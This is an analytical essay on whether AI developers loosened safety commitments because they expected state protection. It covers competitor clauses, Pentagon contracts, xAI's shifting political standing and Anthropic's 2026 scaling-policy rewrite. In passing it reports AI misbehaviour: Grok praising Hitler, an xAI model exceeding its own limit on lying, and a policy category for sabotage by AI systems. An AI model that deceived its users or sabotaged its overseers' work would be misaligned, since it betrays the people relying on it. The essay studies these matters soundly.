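OpenAI kept its strictest rule for models that reach the Critical level. It must halt further development until it has worked out what safeguards such a model needs. The rule first mattered in August 2026, when OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed that its upcoming model Astra might be Critical for cyberattacks. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was rewriting the framework again at the time. OpenAI's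 *Path to Astra* confirmed the rating on 1 September and still referred to the April 2025 framework.

When a company rewrites a rule just as the rule starts to constrain it, there is reason for suspicion. The company might want to release a model, or it might have learned what the rule needed only from a real case. Here, Constantin also reports new monitoring that adds about 20% in computing overhead, and an expense of that size is better evidence of care than policy wording.

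### Competitor clauses as evidence

A competitor clause lets a developer relax its safeguards because rivals have weaker ones. OpenAI added one in April 2025 that allows it to lower its requirements if another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first rigorously confirm that such a release has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and remain more protective than the rival.

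Google DeepMind's clause has fewer conditions. Since version 3.0 of its framework, the company may take other publicly available models into account when it decides whether its safeguards are adequate. It reasons that releasing its own model adds little risk if those models are about as capable and have few safeguards. Its security can also count as adequate if it matches that of similar models. The company does not have to protect its models better than a rival does, or announce that it has relied on that rival's weak protections.

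Stelling and colleagues are only partly right in reporting that version 2.0 contained no such provision. In that version, Google DeepMind already said that its adoption of the framework's protocols "may depend" on whether other organisations adopted similar ones. It could also lower its recommended security if its model was no more capable than others on the market. Version 3.0 removed the general condition and introduced a narrower one for releases. A researcher who dated the competitor clause to September 2025 and looked for a change in competition that summer would therefore be examining the wrong period.

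The reasoning behind these clauses has some merit, because one more model with a dangerous ability may add little harm if that ability is already freely available. In the model of testing time, a rival's careless release therefore lowers H, the harm that the developer expects its own model to cause, and raises k, the cost of delay. Both changes reduce testing. But the company profits from judging the added harm to be small, and an attacker who fails with one model may succeed with another.

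Competitor clauses also link companies' standards. Stelling and colleagues argue that if one developer lowers its safeguards, it lowers the baseline for all the others. As a counterargument, they cite the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which has noted that fixed thresholds could disadvantage careful companies if their competitors go ahead with weaker safeguards. A developer can set the baseline without having published any promises. DeepSeek, for example, had no framework at the time of the study.

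This link could hide moral hazard. Suppose a developer that expects state protection cuts its testing from 2.3 months to 1.6, and a rival that expects none uses its competitor clause to do the same. Comparing the two would show no effect of protection, although protection caused both cuts. To detect the effect, a researcher would have to find out which company cut its testing first.

Even so, a competitor clause is direct evidence that a company was thinking about rivals when it wrote its rules. It is weaker evidence that rivals were the real reason for loosening them. Rivals make a respectable excuse, and a framework is no likelier than Anthropic's prospectus to mention an expected rescue. Suppose an outsider initially thinks competition and expected protection equally likely to have caused a change. If 60% of companies driven by competition would write a competitor clause, and 40% of those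 driven by protection would write one as cover, finding a clause raises the probability of competition only from 50% to 60%. (The percentages are invented.)

A missing clause is not strong evidence that a developer faces no competition, either. Neither xAI's first draft nor its June 2026 framework has one, yet xAI competes with the same companies that OpenAI and Google DeepMind do.

### The reasons companies give

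OpenAI gave four reasons for its 2025 revision: stronger models need safeguards that take more planning, more frequent releases need tests that can keep up, more companies are building frontier models, and the field has gained experience. The first and last reasons concern preparation and learning, while the second and third are consistent with competitive pressure. OpenAI also publicly acknowledged that faster releases had shaped how it tests, which outsiders can check against its launch dates.

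Google DeepMind explained less. The "Past Updates and Changes" section of Version 3.0 gives only the dates of earlier versions. Stelling and colleagues argue that without a record of changes and the reasons for them, outsiders cannot tell whether a developer has adapted its framework or weakened it. They contrast this with Anthropic, which published a long explanation in 2026 when it dropped its promise to pause on its own. An explanation is most useful when it includes evidence others can examine, such as test results showing that an old threshold stopped harmless models.

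The frameworks do rely on the state in one way. In August 2025, xAI wrote that its models posed an acceptable nuclear risk, partly because governments guard nuclear material so strictly that information from a chatbot would have no practical use. Google DeepMind similarly recommends only moderate security for models that help with cyberattacks, partly because society may adapt and defences may improve.

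In both cases, a company takes less care because it expects someone else to prevent the harm, whereas moral hazard requires it to expect someone else to pay for the harm. In the model of testing time, guards around a uranium store reduce H, the expected harm, while a government promise to compensate victims raises s, the share of the harm that the state absorbs. xAI's argument can be sensible if the guards are good. It would become a sign of moral hazard if xAI kept relying on the guards after learning that they had failed.

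## Conduct after military contracts and shifts in political favour

Military officials who rely on a developer's models may be reluctant to let the developer fail, or to punish it after an accident. If this reluctance made developers less careful, we would expect them to have loosened their safety practices after winning military work, and those closest to the government to have loosened them most.

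### The contracts

OpenAI won a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million in June 2025. On 14 July, the Pentagon's digital and AI office announced awards with the same ceiling to Anthropic, Google and xAI (CDAO, 2025). Breaking Defense (2025) describes the July awards as $600 million split evenly. All four companies were to build prototype AI tools for uses from logistics to "warfighting".

These awards are of little use for detecting moral hazard. Four leading developers received the same maximum sum within about a month, so the awards don't distinguish between them. The sums were also not large enough to make a company too important to lose. OpenAI's two-year contract could bring in at most $100 million a year, about 0.5% of the company's annualised revenue in 2025.

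Bigger differences appeared in 2026, when the Pentagon negotiated the use of these models on its classified networks.

| Developer | Classified agreement | Reported terms |
|---|---|---|
| xAI | February 2026 | All lawful uses |
| OpenAI | 27 February 2026 | All lawful purposes, but OpenAI controls its own safeguards |
| Google | 27 April 2026 | All lawful uses, and Google adjusts its safety settings on request |
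| Anthropic | None | Refused to allow all lawful uses |

Axios' *Musk's xAI and Pentagon reach deal to use Grok in classified systems* (2026) reported the xAI agreement on 23 February. For Google, the terms come from a report in The Information that Axios' *Congress stalls on military AI as Google and the Pentagon strike deal* (2026) summarises. On 1 May, the War Department's *Classified Networks AI Agreements* announced agreements with eight companies, including these three. (The Trump administration now calls the Department of Defense the Department of War.)

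### Policies that changed before the contracts

Google promised in 2018 not to develop AI for weapons or for certain kinds of surveillance. According to EPIC's *Google Rolls Back Responsible AI Principles* (2025), the promise followed an outcry over Project Maven, a Pentagon contract that Google then chose not to renew. Google dropped the promise on 4 February 2025. The deleted passage was headed "AI applications we will not pursue", according to Love, Solon and Alba's *Google nixes language on weapons in AI principles* (2025). Asked about the change, Google pointed to a blog post arguing that democracies should lead in AI development. Fortune's *Google axes its promise not to use AI for weapons or surveillance* (2025) notes that Google's chief executive had attended President Trump's inauguration a few weeks earlier.

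In 2024, OpenAI removed its ban on "military and warfare" uses, according to The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (2026).

Both companies changed their policies before they won their contracts, so they can't have been reacting to the awards, but they may have loosened their rules to win them. This is the problem of reverse timing. If Google relaxed its policy in February to win work in July, comparing its policies in June and August would show no change. A comparison starting in January would show the loosening, but Google might have relaxed its policy because it hoped for a new customer, not because it felt protected. The study of German savings banks dealt with a similar problem by leaving out the two years in which the case over the guarantees was pending. That is harder to do here because outsiders don't know when a company first hoped for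 military work.

Google probably did not give up a well-known promise for $200 million. It may have wanted to win larger defence contracts later, build good relations with a new administration, or compete with Amazon and Microsoft, which had never made such a promise.

Google DeepMind published version 2.0 of its safety framework on the same day it dropped the pledge. The pledge limited what customers could do with Google's technology. The framework covers models that could cause severe harm no matter who uses them, so a company can abandon a pledge like this one without changing its framework.

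### What the contract records show

In September 2026, The Intercept published findings from more than 400 pages of contract documents, which it had obtained through a freedom of information lawsuit with help from Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology. All four original contracts provide for a close exchange of information. The Pentagon could brief the companies on its missions, threats and plans for AI. The companies would brief the Pentagon on their models and future trends, take part in simulated crises and forecast the risks of upcoming models.

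Managers in such a relationship might pick up hints about how officials would treat them after an accident. But The Intercept reports no clause promising to cover a company's losses or excuse its mistakes. One could still exist, because the government redacted much of the material.

The most disputed document concerns OpenAI. The Intercept's *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No* (2026) describes an expanded version of the company's contract, labelled P00003. Among other things, the contract requires OpenAI to deliver "OpenAI Mission Models", defined as models designed for national security that have "minimal refusal rates". It does not specify which requests the models should stop refusing.

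OpenAI says it rejected this language, the Pentagon agreed to remove it, and it "does not appear in our executed contract". By this account, the document was an early draft. A Pentagon spokesman said the phrase is not in any active contract with OpenAI.

There are reasons to doubt that account. The Intercept had asked only for final contracts, and none of the documents it received was marked as a draft. A separate page, which both sides signed on 6 February 2026, indicates that OpenAI agreed that day to a version of P00003. A government lawyer first confirmed that the document with the clause was the signed contract, then withdrew the confirmation hours later, after The Intercept had contacted OpenAI. Days later the lawyer said that it was not the final version and that the correct one would follow. The next version, dated 27 February, has a section with the same heading, but the government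 blacked out all of its text. (The Intercept is also suing OpenAI over copyright.)

So the documents show what the Pentagon wanted, but not whether OpenAI agreed to it. The signed version of P00003 would settle the question.

### OpenAI's agreement for classified use

OpenAI signed its classified agreement on 27 February 2026, while the Pentagon was in open conflict with Anthropic. Altman called the deal "definitely rushed". OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026), posted the next day, rules out using the company's technology for mass surveillance of Americans, directing autonomous weapons, or high-stakes automated decisions such as social credit scores.

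The company says it will enforce these limits by running the models only in the cloud, keeping control of its own safeguards and involving staff with security clearances. It also says it is not supplying models with their guardrails off. If that is true, the agreement is hard to reconcile with a promise of minimal refusals, unless "minimal refusals" meant only fewer refusals of legitimate requests.

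The published contract language is weaker than the list of banned uses suggests. It allows the system to be used for "all lawful purposes" and bars it from independently directing autonomous weapons only where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control. In a July letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Warren (2026) points out that no law prohibits the Pentagon from using lethal autonomous weapons. The limit therefore depends largely on the Pentagon's own policy.

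OpenAI replies that the contract refers to today's laws and policies, so later changes would not weaken its limits. In the published passage, however, the only dated reference to the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is in a sentence about testing, and the clause on human control has no date. Whether later changes could weaken the limits became a practical question in June, when the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) ordered the Pentagon to revise that directive within 90 days.

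The memorandum also tells agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. OpenAI says in its post that it can update its own classifiers, the filters that detect forbidden uses. It is unclear whether the company could still tighten those filters if the Pentagon objected.

OpenAI made the agreement's surveillance terms stricter after signing it. An amendment announced on 2 March bars deliberate tracking of Americans, including through personal data bought from commercial sellers. The Pentagon also confirmed that its intelligence agencies, such as the NSA, would need a separate agreement.

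Google seems to have kept less control. eWeek's *Google’s New Pentagon AI Deal Sparks Concern Over ‘Irreparable Damage’* quotes contract wording that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight. But the contract gives Google no right to veto lawful government decisions.

### What would count as moral hazard?

A military customer may need a model that answers questions the public version refuses. ChatGPT declined when The Intercept asked it to help rank targets for drone strikes, which is sensible for a consumer product but would make it useless to a military planner. A developer that supplies a more permissive version is meeting a customer's specification, though it may be wrong to do so. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety engineer now at the AI Now Institute, told The Intercept that minimal refusal probably means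 little or no safeguards. But supplying such a model would not show that OpenAI had become less careful with the models it sells to everyone else.

If developers had weakened their safeguards against catastrophic risk for all users, the change should appear in their safety frameworks and public models. There is little evidence from the timing that military contracts caused such a change. OpenAI rewrote its framework two months before its first military contract. Google DeepMind published a stricter version of its framework ten days before Google signed its classified agreement. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra with extensive safeguards against cyberattacks six months after signing its agreement.

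Permissive military models could still affect the public. Someone might steal one, or a developer might reuse its training data in a commercial model. Researchers could look for signs of such reuse by asking each company's public models from before and after its classified agreement the same dangerous questions. If OpenAI's and Google's models began to refuse less while Anthropic's did not, that would suggest that military work had made the public models more permissive, though not that the companies felt protected.

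The best evidence in a contract that a company expects state protection would be an indemnity, a promise by the government to pay claims against the company. Forbearance would be harder to find. GovCIO's *Hegseth Unveils ‘Wartime Footing’ for Military AI in Strategy Document* reports that a new Barrier Removal Board can waive any non-statutory requirement that slows the delivery of AI to the military. A waiver might spare a supplier some paperwork or testing, but not a lawsuit or a fine under California's AI law.

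Meeting a government specification can bring legal protection. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the US Supreme Court held that a military contractor can escape liability for a design defect if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the product met them, and the contractor warned of dangers that it knew about and the government did not. Courts might not extend this rule to language models, and "minimal refusal rates" is a vague specification. But a developer that followed detailed Pentagon instructions could reasonably hope for some protection if the military version of its model caused harm, though it would have no such defence for a public model.

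### Selection and secrecy

The Pentagon has openly preferred AI suppliers that place few limits on military use. In January 2026, Hegseth ordered officials to put "any lawful use" language into every contract for AI services within 180 days, according to Defense One's *Grok is in, ethics are out in Pentagon’s new AI-acceleration strategy* (2026). His memo also requires the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military uses, as quoted in the R Street Institute's *Tech leader*.

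Comparing military contractors with other developers creates a selection problem. Suppose two developers refuse 90% of requests for help with weapons, two others refuse 50%, and the Pentagon signs only with the second pair. The contractors' refusal rate will be 40 percentage points lower than the other developers', although no contract has changed anyone's behaviour. Comparing each company with its own past would avoid this error, but would not account for companies that changed their conduct before they signed a contract.

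Willingness also varied within companies, which a single label such as "military contractor" hides. Tom's Hardware reports that in February 2026 Google withdrew from a $100 million contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review. Two months later it signed the classified agreement. Axios' *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma* (2026) reports that xAI was the only frontier developer bidding in the Pentagon's contest for autonomous drone software, while OpenAI limited its part to turning voice commands into digital instructions.

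The June memorandum gives suppliers another reason to loosen their restrictions. It directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies, with exceptions of up to a year where national security requires them. A developer might drop a restriction to keep its contract even if it expected no help after an accident. The Pentagon also says it wants to avoid depending on any one supplier. It has eight companies on its classified networks, so each has less reason to think it is indispensable.

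Secrecy makes this conduct harder to study. By July 2026 the Pentagon had not given Congress the terms of the eight agreements, according to Warren, who asked whether they were identical and whether any company had received terms that Anthropic was not offered. Researchers would need to know how the terms differ to compare the companies. Even the existence of a contract can escape notice. Poulson's *OpenAI contract with U.S. Cyber Command went unnoticed* describes a $3.5 million deal with the military's cyberwarfare command that the public could view only after logging in to a government database. If researchers don't know when a company began working with the military, they may count its conduct under a contract as conduct without one.

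The Intercept's records include a "System Oversight" section from OpenAI's February agreement, but it is entirely redacted. They contain no such section for Google or xAI, though The Intercept was still waiting for those companies' classified agreements. The records therefore do not show whether OpenAI accepted more or less oversight than its rivals.

### xAI and the changes in Musk's standing

xAI is the closest thing to a test of political favour, because its owner's relations with the president changed quickly and in public. Elon Musk was a major donor to Trump's campaign and then ran DOGE, the administration's cost-cutting effort, until the end of May 2025. The open break came on 5 June. The Independent dates Musk's apology to six days later and a new quarrel to three weeks after that.

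Space War's *Elon Musk's xAI inks Pentagon deal for contentious Grok chatbot* (2025) reports that xAI's chatbot Grok praised Adolf Hitler in some of its answers after the company updated it on 7 July. Grok also called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and removed the posts. The Pentagon announced its award to xAI a week after the update.

| Period | xAI's relations with the government | xAI's safety conduct |
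|---|---|---|
| February to May 2025 | Musk advises Trump and runs DOGE | Publishes a draft safety framework, then misses its deadline for an update |
| June to July 2025 | Musk and Trump fall out; the Pentagon award follows | Grok praises Hitler; xAI releases Grok 4 without a safety report |
| August to September 2025 | The White House reportedly intervenes for Grok; civilian agencies gain access | Publishes the late framework and Grok 4's model card, then releases a model that exceeds its limit on lying |
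| December 2025 to February 2026 | Hegseth brings Grok onto Pentagon networks; xAI signs a classified agreement | Issues a framework stating that it complies with California's law |
| May to June 2026 | The Pentagon confirms the classified work | Agrees to government testing before release; its new framework has no numerical limits |

If xAI's conduct had depended on expected protection, the company should have been least careful while Musk was in the government and more careful after his break with the president. It did miss its deadline while he was in favour, or within days of his leaving. But the Grok incident and the release of Grok 4 without a report came during the feud, when Musk had less reason to expect the president's help. xAI published the late documents before relations had clearly recovered, which fits the prediction better, though it may have done so because of that summer's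 criticism of Grok.

However, the public quarrel may not reflect what xAI's managers expected. *The MechaHitler defense contract is raising red flags* cites reports that the Pentagon had not considered xAI for such work before March 2025, when Musk was still in government. The Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Questions Pentagon Awarding $200 Million Contract to Integrate Elon Musk’s “Grok* (2025) reports that a former contracting official said the award "came out of nowhere" after other companies had been under consideration for months. If talks began in the spring and continued through the feud, xAI's managers may never have felt abandoned.

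These accounts raise the possibility that favouritism helped xAI win the contract, but they do not show that anyone promised to protect the company from the consequences of an accident.

Civilian procurement offers better evidence about whether xAI was excused. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for federal agencies, had been preparing a deal with xAI and met its representatives on 4 June, the day before Musk's break with Trump. GSA dropped the deal because of Grok's antisemitic posts, according to a Wired report summarised by FedScoop. An employee told Wired that GSA's managers were still asking "Where are we on Grok?" in the week after the incident (quoted in The Independent). Wired later reported that the White House had told GSA to make Grok available "ASAP" (Landymore, *White House Orders Government Workers to Deploy Elon Musk’s “MechaHitler” AI*).

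Before GSA made Grok available to agencies, its AI safety team tested Grok 3 and Grok 4 and tried to reproduce the reported problems, a GSA official told FedScoop. On 25 September, GSA (2025) announced an agreement that let agencies use Grok for 42 cents. Fortune (2025) reported that more than 30 advocacy groups had asked the government to keep Grok out of its systems.

xAI lost the government as a customer after a serious failure and then won it back, reportedly with help from the White House. Its managers could have concluded that political support would limit the commercial damage from the next failure. But a price of 42 cents is too low to count as a bailout, and being allowed to sell to the government again is different from having the government pay victims or waive a penalty.

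xAI's later conduct does not clearly show that it drew this conclusion. About a month before the GSA agreement, it exceeded its own limit on lying. By June 2026 it had removed its numerical limits, which fits legal caution better than political favour, but had also agreed to government testing.

The Grok incident is also the wrong kind of failure for testing moral hazard, because it was a public embarrassment and not a rare disaster. Millions of people could see the posts within hours, and advertisers and customers could react without waiting for the government. A simpler explanation is that xAI chose to sell a product with fewer safeguards, since Musk marketed Grok as "unfiltered".

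Even a clear pattern would be difficult to interpret, because xAI is one company and the political changes came only weeks apart. Developing a model takes months, so xAI must have done much of the work on Grok 4 while Musk was in the government, although it released the model during the feud. A researcher could therefore assign the missing safety report to a period of favour or one of conflict, depending on whether they use the date of the model's development or its release.

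### Government testing after the contracts

Some conduct became stricter after the contracts. On 5 May 2026, four days after the Pentagon announced its eight classified agreements, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI agreed to let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) test their models before release. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations of various developers' models, some of them unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

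Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with reduced safeguards, or none. This can be part of careful testing, because evaluators need to know what a model could do if someone got past its defences. A researcher who counted every permissive model a company supplied to the government against that company would therefore misread some careful testing as negligence.

The agreement was a real change for xAI. In August 2025, the company had dropped its promise to have outsiders test its safeguards, and nine months later it gave federal evaluators access to its models before launch. The announcement does not specify how long the evaluators will have with each model, and it describes any resulting product changes as voluntary.

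The military contracts probably did not cause the testing. OpenAI and Anthropic reached their first agreements with the same body in August 2024, as MeriTalk notes, well before the Pentagon awards. Anthropic also has a testing agreement but no contract for the Pentagon's new classified deployments. A government worried about powerful models may want both to use them and to inspect them.

Testing could reduce moral hazard, as an insurer's inspections do, by letting the government see how much care a developer takes. But the government can act on what it sees only if it is willing to withhold something, such as a contract. Testing could also strengthen a developer's expectation of being excused. If officials examined a model, raised no objection and put it to use, the developer could later argue that the government shared responsibility for what the model did.

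The June memorandum goes further and offers willing companies help protecting their models from theft, including threat intelligence, joint exercises with simulated attacks and staff vetting. This could make the models more secure than the companies would make them alone. It could also lead a developer to spend less on its own security, in which case total protection might hardly change. To tell which had happened, an outsider would need to know what a developer spent on security before and after the help began, but developers do not publish those figures.

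## Anthropic's 2026 policy change during its dispute with the Pentagon

If expected state protection makes developers less careful, a developer that falls out with the government should become more careful. Anthropic appears to have done the opposite. On 24 February 2026 it issued a new version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, that dropped an implied promise to pause development if it could not make its models safe enough. The same day, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms or face severe penalties.

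This looks like evidence against moral hazard. Its strength depends on when Anthropic decided to change the policy and on what the Pentagon's threats led Anthropic's managers to expect from the government.

### From trusted supplier to supply chain risk

Anthropic and the Pentagon had a good relationship for most of 2025. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model Claude since 2024, and the Pentagon had given the company a top secret facility clearance after vetting it for 18 months. In July 2025 Anthropic won the same award as Google and xAI. Its terms were looser for military users than for ordinary customers and allowed offensive cyber operations, for example, but they always banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.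 These bans were only written terms, because Anthropic could neither see what the military asked Claude to do nor shut the model down.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked for the right to put Claude to "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for such warfare, and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance AI makes possible. He repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

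At a meeting on 24 February, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called Anthropic's concerns "understandable". He then demanded that Anthropic accept all lawful uses by 5 p.m. on 27 February. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk and stop it from working with the Pentagon, the Pentagon's partners or any other federal agency. Alternatively, he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government compel companies to supply what national defence requires, and make Anthropic provide Claude without the restrictions.

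Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. At 3:47 p.m. the next day, before the deadline, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, with six months for the Pentagon and others to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth announced the designation and forbade military contractors to do any business with the company. He signed the formal papers on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the official who had negotiated with Amodei, sent Amodei new contract language and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

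Anthropic challenged the two designations in separate courts because Hegseth had made them under different laws, as the company explained in an appeal brief (Anthropic, 2026). In San Francisco, federal judge Rita Lin suspended one designation and the wider bans on 26 March but left the Pentagon free to change suppliers (Lin, 2026). In Washington, an appeals court refused on 8 April to suspend the other designation (The Volokh Conspiracy, *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation*, 2026).

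On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims (Huamani 2026, Associated Press). She found that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its criticism. The Pentagon had justified the designation partly by warning that Anthropic might disable Claude during a military operation. By the time of the ruling, the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model and was arguing only that it could not trust Anthropic.

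On 25 September, however, the Washington court upheld the other designation by two votes to one (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority rejected the claim of retaliation and accepted Hegseth's argument that Anthropic's restrictions could compromise military operations. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the full court probably will, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

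Anthropic told the court that the designation had cost it billions of dollars in business. Its loss of favour was therefore much more serious than xAI's during Elon Musk's quarrel with the president.

### What version 3.0 changed

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, before any other developer had such a framework. It consisted mainly of if-then commitments, under which Anthropic had to have certain safeguards in place before going further if a model reached a certain level of ability. The company called each set of safeguards an AI Safety Level (ASL). It activated ASL-3, which mainly guards against misuse for chemical and biological weapons, in May 2025. It left ASL-4 and above largely undefined.

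Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a post for the research organisation GovAI, compare the new policy with its predecessors. The main differences are these:

| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied whenever safeguards were inadequate | Promised only in certain situations that depend on competitors |
| ASL-3 safeguards | Required | Kept |
| Security against theft by state-level attackers | Required for more capable models | Recommended for the whole industry |
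| AI that automates AI research | Safety case required once a model could replace an entry-level researcher | Safety case recommended for the whole industry, at a higher threshold |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Covered | Removed |
| Sabotage by AI systems | No separate category | Added |
| Regular public reporting | Reports on particular models and safeguards | A Risk Report every three to six months and a Frontier Safety Roadmap |

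Anthropic weakened its promises about future models, which are the most likely to cause a catastrophe, but did not lower any safeguard already in place.

In a Risk Report, Anthropic must assess the overall danger from its models and explain why it went ahead with them. It must also cover models that only staff use, if they pose significant additional risks. In the Roadmap, Anthropic sets public goals, such as becoming better at finding ways around Claude's safeguards than the hundreds of outsiders it pays to look for them. Anthropic calls these goals ambitious but achievable and does not treat them as hard commitments.

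Most of this is self-reporting. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires an outside review only when a report is heavily redacted and covers a "highly capable" model, meaning one that could compress two years of recent AI progress into one year. Anthropic itself decides whether both conditions apply.

### A pledge that already depended on rivals

The old promise to pause was weaker than many people believed. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from October 2024, went much further and let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to press the US government to regulate the risk. This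 competitor clause was in a footnote, and Williams and Freund think Anthropic failed to correct the impression that the pledge was binding.

Under Version 3.0, Anthropic starts from weaker requirements and promises to do more in some circumstances, whereas it used to start from strict requirements that it could relax if its rivals were careless. If it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a highly capable model, it will delay its own until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match their precautions, and delay if necessary. It will also try to copy any better safeguard that costs no more than it cost the rival, but will not necessarily delay to do so.

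The reversal matters most when nobody knows how careful rivals are, which Anthropic expects to happen often. In that case, the second version of the policy kept the strict requirements in force, whereas version 3.0 applies the weaker ones.

A single careless rival is also enough to release Anthropic from its promise to match the others. Suppose it has five relevant competitors, and each has an independent 80% chance of being able to make a strong case for safety. The chance that all five can do so is only about one in three. (The numbers are invented.)

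### The reasons Anthropic gave

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) wrote that its thresholds were more ambiguous in practice than it had expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low. But the tests did not show that the risk was high either, and slower laboratory studies were out of date by the time they finished. Anthropic had hoped that crossing a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but the unclear evidence persuaded few people, and the political climate had turned against regulation.

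A single company might also be unable to implement some of the strictest safeguards alone. Anthropic cites a study by the research institute RAND, which found that security able to stop the world's most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from national security agencies.

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, puts more weight on flaws in the old policy. He believed Anthropic would have to pause, perhaps for years, or slow down about as much to meet its future security requirements in time. Judging a model to be over a threshold could therefore do the company enormous damage, and he felt strong pressure to find that models were below it, though he did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgments. He also doubted that a pause would alarm the public into demanding regulation, and expected it to make Anthropic look foolish and help its rivals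 recruit staff and raise money.

Karnofsky works for Anthropic and was defending his own project, but his account of the incentives is plausible, because a rule that heavily penalizes a company for reporting bad news gives it a reason not to find any.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the new policy but came to see it more favourably. They argue that if Anthropic could not make a future model safe enough, it could only pause and fall behind, invoke its competitor clause and carry on, or drop the pledge and explain why. They prefer the last option because they already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause. But they accept that the pledge had some value, since breaking it would have attracted scrutiny from the public and perhaps from regulators. Anthropic would probably attract less attention by calling a danger unacceptable in a Risk Report and defending the release anyway. They also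 worry that other developers will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing anything in return.

According to Slashdot's *Anthropic Drops Flagship Safety Pledge* (2026), Chris Painter of METR, who read an early draft, thought the change showed that Anthropic believed it had to move into "triage mode" because methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping pace with the models.

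### Competition, caution or protection?

The text of version 3.0 fits competition well as an explanation. Anthropic promises to delay if it has a clear lead, which is when delay costs it least. In the earlier model of testing time, a developer with no close rival might lose $0.5 billion for each month of delay instead of $1 billion, and would test for 3.0 months instead of 2.3. A company that expected state protection would have no particular reason to tie its promises to its lead. It could still use competition as a respectable excuse, but that would not require promising more delay when it was ahead.

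Anthropic said that the case for low biological risk had weakened, and it had not concluded that its models were safer. In the model, H, the expected harm from an untested system, had therefore risen or at least become more uncertain, which on its own should have led to stricter promises. Anthropic says it learned how burdensome the old promises would be, and how little they would achieve if nobody else followed.

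Legal caution explains only part of the change. Anthropic moved its legal duties into a separate document and called its goals non-binding, which made it harder for regulators to accuse it of breaking a promise. But it also took on new duties that outsiders can easily check, such as publishing a Risk Report at least every six months, and a company mainly afraid of lawsuits would have avoided such deadlines.

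Moral hazard could explain why Anthropic weakened its promises about the largest disasters and kept its protections against nearer dangers, since a company might do this if it expected the state to bear part of a catastrophic loss. Competition would produce the same pattern, however. Neither Anthropic's announcement nor Karnofsky's account suggests that anyone at the company expected the state to share the loss, but Anthropic had no more reason to mention such an expectation there than in its prospectus.

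### When the change began

Hegseth's ultimatum could not have led Anthropic to write the new policy. Version 3.0 took effect on the day of the meeting, and Painter had already read a draft. Anthropic also could not have rewritten the whole policy and obtained the board's approval, in consultation with a separate trust, in one afternoon. Karnofsky says he had been pushing for the change since February 2025, well before the Pentagon asked Anthropic to allow all lawful uses.

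| Date | Anthropic's relations with the government | Responsible Scaling Policy |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Defence and intelligence agencies already use Claude | Version 2.0 broadens the competitor clause |
| February to May 2025 | The Pentagon starts using special versions of Claude | Karnofsky begins pushing for a rewrite; versions 2.1 and 2.2 keep the old structure |
| June to August 2025 | Anthropic gains security approvals, the Pentagon award and a deal to supply civilian agencies | No new version |
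| Autumn 2025 to January 2026 | The Pentagon demands all lawful uses; negotiations grow tense | No new version |
| 24 February 2026 | Hegseth issues his ultimatum | Version 3.0 takes effect |
| 27 February to 3 March 2026 | Trump and Hegseth ban Anthropic | Version 3.0 remains in force |

These dates also weaken the case as evidence against moral hazard. If Anthropic decided to drop the pledge in the summer of 2025, it did so while its relations with the government were improving. The policy would then fall in the period of conflict only because the company took months to finish it. The same timing problem arose with Grok 4.

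Karnofsky's date also doesn't show when the company decided. He began arguing for a rewrite in February 2025, but Anthropic published two more versions with the old structure after that. Its leaders may have accepted his view at any time between then and the following February, including during the dispute. Minutes of the board's discussions of the draft would narrow this down and might also show whether the negotiations affected the final wording or release date.

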